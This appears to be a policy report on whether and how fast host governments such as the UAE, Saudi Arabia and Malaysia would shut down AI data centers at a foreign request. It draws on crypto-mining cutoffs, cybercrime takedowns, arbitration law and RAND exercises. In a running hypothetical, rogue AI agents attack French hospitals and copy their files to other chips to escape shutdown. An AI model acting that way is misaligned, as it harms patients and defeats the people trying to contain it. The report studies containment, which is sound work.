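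The government was less successful at restricting the miners' electricity. In October 2021 it announced that it would ration power to licensed mines, but Fortune (2022) quotes the researcher Alex de Vries as saying the internet shutdown showed how little the government had managed to limit mining. In January 2022, the national grid company, KEGOC, told miners it would cut their power from the 24th until the end of the month because of shortages.

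Unless the Cambridge location data are badly wrong, some miners in Kazakhstan must have kept mining through at least one of the cuts. The country's capacity averaged 24.8 exahashes per second in January, only 9 percent below its October peak of 27.3. If the network cut and the power cut had each stopped every machine for a week, the average for the rest of the month would have had to be about 45, far more than the country had ever recorded.

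### Malaysia's raids on electricity thieves

Malaysia allows bitcoin mining, but many miners there steal electricity by connecting machines ahead of the meter. The country had 4.6 percent of the world's mining capacity in August 2021, according to Rauchs, whose figure does not separate legal from illegal mining. Utilities can find the thieves by comparing the electricity they send into a neighborhood with the total on its meters. Where the gap is large, inspectors can look for unusual heat, noise or wiring.

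In July 2021, police in Miri, in Malaysian Borneo, used a steamroller to crush 1,069 cryptocurrency mining machines they had seized in raids with the local utility earlier that year. Malaysia's energy ministry told parliament in November 2025 that Tenaga Nasional, the utility for the peninsula, had found 13,827 premises using stolen electricity for mining between 2020 and August 2025, or about 200 a month. Tenaga put its losses at 4.6 billion ringgit, or roughly $1.1 billion.

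The figures show that Malaysian authorities can and routinely do enter buildings and remove computers, but that they were slow to detect the thieves, who had already used a billion dollars' worth of electricity. Nobody knows how many sites the inspectors missed or how many miners moved to another house after a raid.

An AI data center that pays its electricity bills would not leave the same gap between the power supplied and the power metered, and Tenaga could not tell from the meter that one of the data center's customers had lost control of a program.

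### The cutoffs compared

The table covers only ordered cutoffs, so it leaves out Bahrain and the second UAE zone. Time to effect starts at the strike in the UAE case and at the government's announcement or action in the mining cases. For Malaysia, the delay before a raid matters more than the raid itself.

| Case | Who ordered the cut | Time to effect | Share stopped | Share that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
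| Amazon site in the UAE, March 2026 | The local fire service | Probably under an hour | All machines at the site | Most customers, by September |
| Chinese mining ban, 2021 | The national government, through provinces and electricity companies | About five weeks | About 86 percent of capacity at first; 43 percent of the old level was visible again by September | Up to a third of the stopped capacity in two months |
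| Kazakh internet shutdown, January 2022 | The national government | Less than a day | Most mining capacity | None reported; most resumed within five days |
| Kazakh power cut, January 2022 | The national grid company | Unclear; the cut was due on 24 January | Unknown, probably not all | Unknown |
| Malaysian raids since 2020 | Utilities and police | Often months to find a site, then immediate | Everything at a raided site; national share unknown | Unknown |

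The fastest cutoffs affected either one known building or a network that every miner needed. China had to find and disconnect a whole industry, but it stopped most of the machines in little more than a month. It then had trouble keeping them off, because the owners still had the machines and could make money by turning them back on.

A single AI data center would be closer to the Amazon case, provided the host wanted to act. None of these governments was responding to a foreign request. They cut off computers for their own reasons, such as a fire, a protest or an electricity shortage, so the times in the table don't include any delay while one government tries to persuade another.

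### How AI clusters differ from mining machines

A large AI cluster is much harder to hide or move than a cryptocurrency mining operation. A common mining machine in 2021 weighed about 15 kilograms, drew around 3 kilowatts and could run independently of other machines. At 3 kilowatts each, the machines that went from China to Kazakhstan would have used roughly 260 megawatts, more than the first phase of Stargate UAE, but their owners could divide them among hundreds of sheds.

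A 140-kilowatt rack of GB300 chips weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling. Training a large model can take hundreds of these racks, linked by fast connections. Chinese miners shipped their machines in containers and restarted them elsewhere a month later, but the owner of these racks could not easily do the same. The new site would need a building with enough power and cooling, and shipping the racks to some destinations would require an American export licence.

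A cluster of that size is also easy to find, since it usually needs its own substation and is visible in satellite images. If a government cut its power, the owner could hardly restart it secretly using small, scattered sources of electricity.

Small AI programs are much harder to find. The 2,000 rented chips in the French hospital case would fit into 28 of the GB300 racks and draw about 4 megawatts, or 2 percent of the planned capacity of Stargate UAE's first phase. The grid company would not be able to detect the rogue agents from the site's electricity use. Without the operator's help, the government would have to black out a much larger part of the site to stop them.

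A network cut would also affect AI differently from mining. Mining machines need a connection to receive new puzzles and submit answers, so Kazakhstan's internet shutdown made them almost useless, but an isolated AI program can keep running. The hospital attacks would stop, but someone would still have to shut the agents down before restoring the connection.

The biggest difference is that a bitcoin miner has to move his hardware to keep his capacity, while an AI system needs only to copy its files to another set of chips. A terabyte of files would take about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. The system would still need enough free chips at the other end, which is a serious obstacle for a huge training run but a small one for agents that each use a few chips. To prevent such a copy in the hospital case, the carriers would have to cut the cluster's connections,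 or the cloud company would have to lock the agents' accounts, before it finished.

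## Whether a host government would act on a foreign request, and how fast

There seems to be no public record of a government shutting down an AI program because another government asked it to. The closest precedent is cybercrime policing, where police in several countries regularly switch off servers as part of each other's investigations.

### How police get servers abroad switched off

The formal route is mutual legal assistance, in which prosecutors in one country ask another country for evidence. If French police wanted a server in Malaysia, a French prosecutor would write the request and the justice ministry in Paris would send it to Kuala Lumpur. Before any officer went to the data center, Malaysian lawyers would check the request against their own law, which usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. A Council of Europe committee found in 2014 that such requests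 commonly took six to 24 months. The procedure is for collecting evidence, so a server stops only if the police seize it or persuade the company to disconnect it.

The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, speeds up the first step of a foreign request. Each member must keep a 24-hour contact point, which can give technical advice, help find a suspect and get a company to preserve data before it is deleted. But the treaty doesn't give the contact point power to shut down a machine, and a seizure normally still needs a formal request. A 2022 protocol offers faster help when someone's life or safety is in danger, but only between states that have ratified it.

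The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia had not joined the convention as of 2025, although Malaysia had said it intended to. Malaysia has signed a newer United Nations cybercrime convention with a similar network of contacts, which takes effect only after 40 states ratify it. All three countries belong to Interpol, which can pass on a message within minutes but cannot make anyone act on it. Malaysian police do take part in joint operations, including a 26-country Interpol operation against data-stealing malware in early 2025, in which police seized 41 servers.

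Operation Endgame, a campaign against the software criminals use to break into computers, is the best-documented series of takedowns. Fortune (2024) reported on the first round, and Riehle's *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (2025) covers the second. The later figures come from *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025) and *Operation Endgame continues* (2026), both published by Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together.

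| Round | Countries | Servers taken down | Internet domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 7 | More than 100 | More than 2,000 |
| May 2025 | 7 | About 300 | About 650 |
| November 2025 | 10 | 1,025 | 20 |
| June 2026 | 8 | 326 | 142 |

Six countries took part every time: Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. No authority from the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Malaysia appears on the published lists.

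The raids took days, but the preparation took much longer. Eurojust brought the authorities together to plan the June 2026 round, which lasted from Monday to Friday. The agency had been supporting the campaign since 2022, about two years before the first servers went down. According to Digital Watch's *Europol-backed operation shuts down thousands of dark web fraud sites*, Operation Alice, a German-led action against fraudulent websites involving 23 countries, began in March 2026 after an investigation that started in 2021.

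These intervals are a poor guide to how quickly governments would act in an AI emergency. Investigators wait so they can identify suspects and strike everywhere at once, and nobody would have that reason to wait while a rogue AI was attacking hospitals. How the preparation helped is more useful evidence. During the November 2025 round, a Eurojust expert was on hand to deal with judicial requests, and the prosecutors already knew one another and the case. A French prosecutor calling Abu Dhabi for the first time would have none of these advantages.

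Police also don't always need cooperation from every host country. Eurojust's *Servers used for cybercrime around the world taken down* (2026) reports that in March 2026, authorities from eight countries acted against a service that allegedly sold criminals the use of internet addresses in 102 countries. They presumably didn't need the other countries because the service depended on a few central machines. Rogue agents that had copied themselves to several clouds might not depend on any central machines, and then each host country's cooperation would matter.

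Police cooperation also requires a crime, which could be a problem if no human told the agents to attack. French prosecutors can get around this by opening an investigation against persons unknown. Their request would then describe the hospital break-ins as hacking, which is an offence in all three host countries, without yet having to say who or what carried them out.

### How late the warning may come

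A host cannot act on an attack it does not know about, and its legal duty to prevent harm from its territory depends on what it knows. A 2026 case in Australia shows how long notification can take. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal, which held health data according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the entry. Depending on the date in August, the company took 44 to 74 days to learn of the entry and another 10 to 40 days to report it.

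The Australian case is evidence only about noticing an attack, because Australia was the victim and nobody had asked it to shut anything down. An agent that disables a hospital is easier to notice than one that slips into a portal, so the French authorities would probably know within hours that something was wrong. But tracing the attack to a particular cluster could take longer, and a program that copied itself without doing visible damage might run in a host country for weeks before the operator or anyone else raised the alarm.

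The United States and China have agreed to set up a direct line for such warnings. The White House announced this "bilateral communication channel" for incidents on 25 September 2026, after President Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington. China's State Council confirmed it the next day, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. The two texts differ mainly in vocabulary, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" and the Chinese text keeps "artificial intelligence".

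The channel does not appear to be working yet. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as something the two governments were still establishing, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the channel could work, both governments would have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one side notifies the other. They would probably also need technical staff for the job.

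The threshold could decide whether a case like the Australian one gets reported. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which would cover a break-in that caused no damage. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Under his threshold, the French case would qualify if the hospitals were American or Chinese, but the entry into the portal might not.

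Even a finished channel would connect only the US and Chinese governments, and neither can send a technician to a substation in Johor to cut the power. The channel would help most when the operator was American or Chinese. If China traced an attack on its networks to machines that Oracle runs in Abu Dhabi, it could alert Washington, which could pressure Oracle. If the operator were Emirati, Washington would have to relay the warning to the UAE, and the agreement as published includes no procedure for that.

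### What each host would weigh

Once a warning arrives, the host government's decision will depend partly on who is asking. EnterpriseAM is the source for most of the Gulf entries in this table.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ties to the United States | Major Defense Partner, a status that only India shares | Major Non-NATO Ally | No alliance, but joint exercises |
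| Access to American AI chips | No licence needed for approved buyers; G42's approval may lapse in April 2027 | Licences that Washington can revoke | Licences needed, except for companies with an American parent |
| Ties to China | State funds invest there; G42 has divested from Huawei | Huawei has run a cloud service in the kingdom since 2023 | China is the largest trading partner, and Chinese companies both run and rent data centers |
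| Main source of money for the big AI sites | G42 | Humain and its partners | Foreign companies |

An American request would be hard for either Gulf state to refuse. Their plans depend on Nvidia chips for years to come, and switching to AMD or Qualcomm would not help, because those chips need the same American approvals. Both states also rely on American weapons and troops for their defence. France has less to withhold. It has a naval base in Abu Dhabi and a contract to sell the UAE 80 fighter jets, so the UAE would listen to its ambassador. But French officials might get a faster answer if Washington made the request with them.

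Washington's leverage has limits, because American companies want the Gulf's electricity and money. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that "a genuine lock-in effect" exists between these companies and the region. An Abu Dhabi company also bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto venture, for $500 million, and Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether the purchase influenced chip approvals. If officials in Abu Dhabi believed that such ties protected them, they would take a threat to stop chip deliveries less seriously.

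Gulf investors own part of the AI companies as well as the data centers. The Emirati fund MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and in February 2026 it co-led a $30 billion funding round in Anthropic. No Gulf investor owns 5 percent or more of Anthropic, since the company's October stock-market filing would have had to disclose a stake that large. But existing investors expect Anthropic to be worth at least $1.5 trillion, so even a 1 percent stake would be worth at least $15 billion.

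Investment stakes of this size could make a host more or less willing to act. A public shutdown of a rogue Anthropic or OpenAI model would hurt the share price, which gives an investor a reason to keep the incident quiet. An attack that killed people would hurt it far more, which gives the investor a reason to stop the model, and MGX's executives presumably have contacts at the companies they invest in. On balance, a host with such stakes would probably prefer a fast, discreet stop through the control plane to a blackout that customers would notice.

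Prestige also gives the UAE a reason to act. In 2017 it became the first country to appoint a minister for artificial intelligence, and it presents the Abu Dhabi campus as proof that it belongs among the leading AI powers. Switching the campus off at a foreign government's request would be embarrassing, but less so than having ignored a written warning while patients died. A foreign government therefore makes it easier for the host to agree by sending its evidence early and privately.

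The host has a stronger reason to hesitate if a shutdown would also stop its own programs. A state that runs its public services or banking on its own machines cannot easily move them abroad the way many of Amazon's customers did. "Where do you move your workload?" the consultant Jesse Marks asked in an interview with EnterpriseAM about war damage. A deliberate shutdown would create the same difficulty if ministries' programs ran in the same data hall as the rogue agents.

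Malaysia has to consider both China, its largest trading partner, and the United States, whose companies are among the biggest investors in its chip factories and data centers. In May 2025, a deputy minister announced that Malaysia would build a national AI system on Huawei chips. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later, after a White House adviser had drawn attention to them. Malaysia's response to a shutdown request would therefore probably depend on whose program it was. If the United States asked it to stop a Chinese company's program on a Chinese-run cloud, ministers would want to hear from China first, which could take days. A request would be much easier to grant if it came from both the United States and China, or from a victim such as France with technical evidence attached.

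### The obsolescing bargain and imported chips

In 1971, the economist Raymond Vernon described how a foreign investor's bargaining position weakens over time, a pattern scholars now call the obsolescing bargain. Before a company opens a copper mine, it can choose between countries, so the host offers low taxes and easy permits. After digging the mine, the company cannot move it. The host can then raise taxes or demand part ownership, and the company will usually accept because leaving would cost it more.

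Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, a law firm's note for investors, applies the same reasoning to AI. A software business can move its staff and programs, but a campus that depends on one grid connection, one water system and one set of permits generally cannot move, so the host gains leverage once the money is spent. Brookings warns that host states could use this leverage over the United States during a diplomatic dispute or crisis.

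The comparison with mining doesn't hold for the chips. A government that takes over a copper mine can go on selling ore for decades, but one that takes over an AI cluster gets machines that will be obsolete in about five years, and it needs American permission to replace them. To keep the cluster up to date, a host would have to replace about a fifth of the chips every year on average, so the bargain would come up for renewal with each order. The buildings, substations and power plant fit Vernon's model better, since they last for decades and nobody can ship them home.

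The model also assumes that the money is foreign. In Malaysia it mostly is, and Microsoft or Google would be in roughly the position of the mining company. In Abu Dhabi, G42 is paying for Stargate UAE, so the host would risk its own investment in a dispute with Washington. Emirati officials would be left with empty buildings, while Nvidia could sell its next chips to other customers.

Time matters more than either of these corrections. A rogue AI may do its damage in a day, long before a halt in chip deliveries would reduce the host's computing power. The threat of a halt would influence the host's leaders only if they expected the US government to hold a refusal against them when they next applied for chips.

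The host's leverage over the operator could also speed up a shutdown. A company that cannot leave Malaysia has a strong reason to obey a Malaysian order, including an order to stop a customer's program. The obsolescing bargain predicts how much the host can get from the company, but not whether the host will use that leverage to help a foreign government or to resist one.

### Retaliation: the Nexperia case

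A host that intervenes in a foreign company's operations may also face reprisals from the company's home state. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take powers over Nexperia, a chip maker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The government said it feared that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production capacity out of Europe. The order let the economy minister block or reverse company decisions for up to a year, but the factories could keep working. An Amsterdam court separately suspended the chief executive.

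China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. The chips were simple and cheap, but carmakers around the world used them, and about 70 percent of those Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico. China began to grant exemptions in November, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order, 50 days after issuing it. The suspension did not restore normal supplies because the company's European and Chinese halves kept quarrelling.

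The case is a warning for countries like Malaysia that host Chinese-run data centers. If Malaysian officials seized one without Beijing's agreement, China could respond by restricting an unrelated product, which might hurt companies that had nothing to do with the dispute. The United States could similarly withhold chips from a host that took over an American-run cluster.

But the Dutch government took over management against the owner's wishes, potentially for a year. An order to end one program for a few days would cost the operator only that customer's rent, and the operator might welcome it. Retaliation is most likely if the home state thinks the safety reason is a pretext. The host could reduce that suspicion by sharing its evidence with the home state before acting, but this would delay the order.

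### Compensation and the price of an idle day

A foreign investor may also be able to take the host state to international arbitration under an investment treaty. More than 2,600 such treaties are in force, according to Quinn Emanuel. Arbitrators normally award money and would be unlikely to order the host to reconnect a cluster, so a treaty claim would not stop a shutdown, though the fear of one might make officials hesitate.

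A short shutdown would rarely count as expropriation, which usually requires a lasting loss of most of an investment's value. The investor would have a better chance under the promise of "fair and equitable treatment", which most of the treaties contain. It could win if the host acted arbitrarily, for instance by cutting off an American cloud company while letting a local competitor keep running the same dangerous program. It would probably lose if the host had evidence of danger, treated all operators alike and restored the power once the danger passed.

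A justified shutdown could still become unlawful if it dragged on. Ontario suspended offshore wind development because it said the science was too uncertain, although it had already given a company called Windstream a contract for the electricity. In 2016 a tribunal found that the government had done relatively little to resolve that uncertainty while leaving Windstream in limbo, and it awarded the company 25.2 million Canadian dollars. A host that shut down a cluster on suspicion and then failed to investigate for a year would be in a similar position.

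Permanent closures cost far more. After Germany decided in 2011 to phase out nuclear power early, the Swedish company Vattenfall claimed €4.3 billion for two plants and settled for €1.425 billion. Governments that lose such cases usually pay voluntarily or settle. According to Quinn Emanuel, a study of cases at the main arbitration center found that they did so for about 90 percent of damages awards with a known outcome.

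Many newer treaties contain an exception for essential security. Some versions are self-judging, meaning the state decides what its security requires and the arbitrators check at most whether it acted in good faith. Other versions leave that decision to the arbitrators. Few cases have tested these clauses on digital infrastructure. Huawei brought one against Sweden in January 2022, after Sweden excluded the company's equipment from new mobile networks on security grounds, and Quinn Emanuel lists it as pending.

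A security exception might not cover the hospital case, because such exceptions usually protect the host's own security and the victims are in France. The host could argue that agents able to break into French hospitals could break into its own. Some treaties also exempt what a state does to fulfil its duties to maintain international peace, which would help if the Security Council had ordered the shutdown. Without an exception, the host could plead necessity, but tribunals have ruled inconsistently on that defense. Argentina pleaded it in several cases over its 2001–02 economic crisis, and one tribunal rejected the plea while another accepted it for part of the period.

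The United States has no investment treaty in force with the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Malaysia, so American companies can't sue those governments directly under one. Oracle or Microsoft could still sue through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the host state, if it had made the investment through that subsidiary before the dispute was foreseeable. Japan has a treaty with the UAE, so SoftBank might have a direct claim if it owned part of the Abu Dhabi cluster.

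How much would the investor actually lose? Suppose that a cluster of 1 gigawatt costs $30 billion and that the owner writes it off evenly over five years. Each day of its life then uses up:

$30 billion ÷ (5 × 365) = $16.4 million

So one idle day wastes about $16 million of equipment and buildings, not counting lost revenue. Adding the two losses would double-count, because customers' payments have to cover the write-off as well as power, staff and profit. The $16 million is somewhat too high because five years is too short a period for the buildings. If a third of the money went into structures and power equipment that last 15 years, the daily amount would fall to about $13 million.

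A narrower shutdown costs much less. At the same rate, shutting down the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE for a day would waste about $3.3 million. Shutting down the 2,000 chips in the hospital case, which draw about 4 megawatts, would waste roughly $66,000 a day. Even the full $16 million is only about 0.05% of the cluster's cost. Money alone would hardly justify another day of the attack on the hospitals. A host that refused would more likely be worried about its own services on the site, or about customers who would not return.

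By contrast, a thirty-day shutdown at full size would waste almost $500 million, and customers with deadlines would leave well before it ended. Officials may therefore agree to a shutdown more easily if the request specifies the conditions under which they could turn the machines back on.

### What emergency exercises assume about the host

Governments and researchers have rehearsed AI emergencies, but the published exercises provide little information about persuading a host government. In 2025 the American research organization RAND ran one scenario four times, with about 50 people in total playing the US president's senior security advisers (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Roughly a third of the participants were current or former American officials.

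In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they suspected. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if it was China, but wanted China's help locking down networks if it was a rogue AI, and they saw that they could hardly do both. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

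This matters for a foreign request because a government that suspects the host or the host's ally will not start by sending the host evidence. The players found a few steps worth taking no matter who was to blame, such as isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised. They also noted that shutting down robots and similar machines would require cooperation from the companies that make them, including foreign ones. But every player had an American role, so no one could refuse on behalf of the UAE. The organizers also supplied the attribution, which real investigators would have to establish and then prove to a sceptical ministry.

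*AI National Security Scenarios*, by the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, describes a similar exercise in Canada. The think tank spent a day in spring 2025 working through AI scenarios with the federal government's Privy Council Office. The participants came from government, universities and business.

In another RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) deliberately sets host consent aside. He asks what the United States could do by itself, at short notice, against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. He examines three global measures and leaves out cutting power to data centers because it is a local one.

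The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the pulse tenfold, and many data centers are built much like that. The pulse would probably damage the electricity grid more than the chips. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and strike back.

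Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but might not work. Twelve organizations, nine of them American, run the servers at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. If all twelve switched off their servers, most name lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would require disabling more than 1,500 exchange points and 600 undersea cables, as well as satellites and private lines. Vermeer considers that impossible in the time available.

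His third option is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power the rogue AI needs or to find and delete it. He thinks this is more promising than the other two options but highly speculative, since these programs might also get out of control. They would also have to break into computers in other countries, so this option would not avoid the host's objections for long.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments need to plan with partners before a crisis because they will have no time to start during one. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also recommends international coordination and rapid containment. Vermeer notes that authorities might cut the power to a cluster or region if they know the rogue system is there. In a Gulf data center,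 that option needs the host's agreement, which his study excluded by considering only what Washington could do alone.

An exercise could measure how long that agreement takes. One team would play the French investigators, who have incomplete evidence while hospitals are going offline. A second would play the host's energy, telecommunications and foreign ministries, and a third would play the American operator and its lawyers. The organizers would record the time from the first telephone call until someone sent the stop command or opened a breaker.
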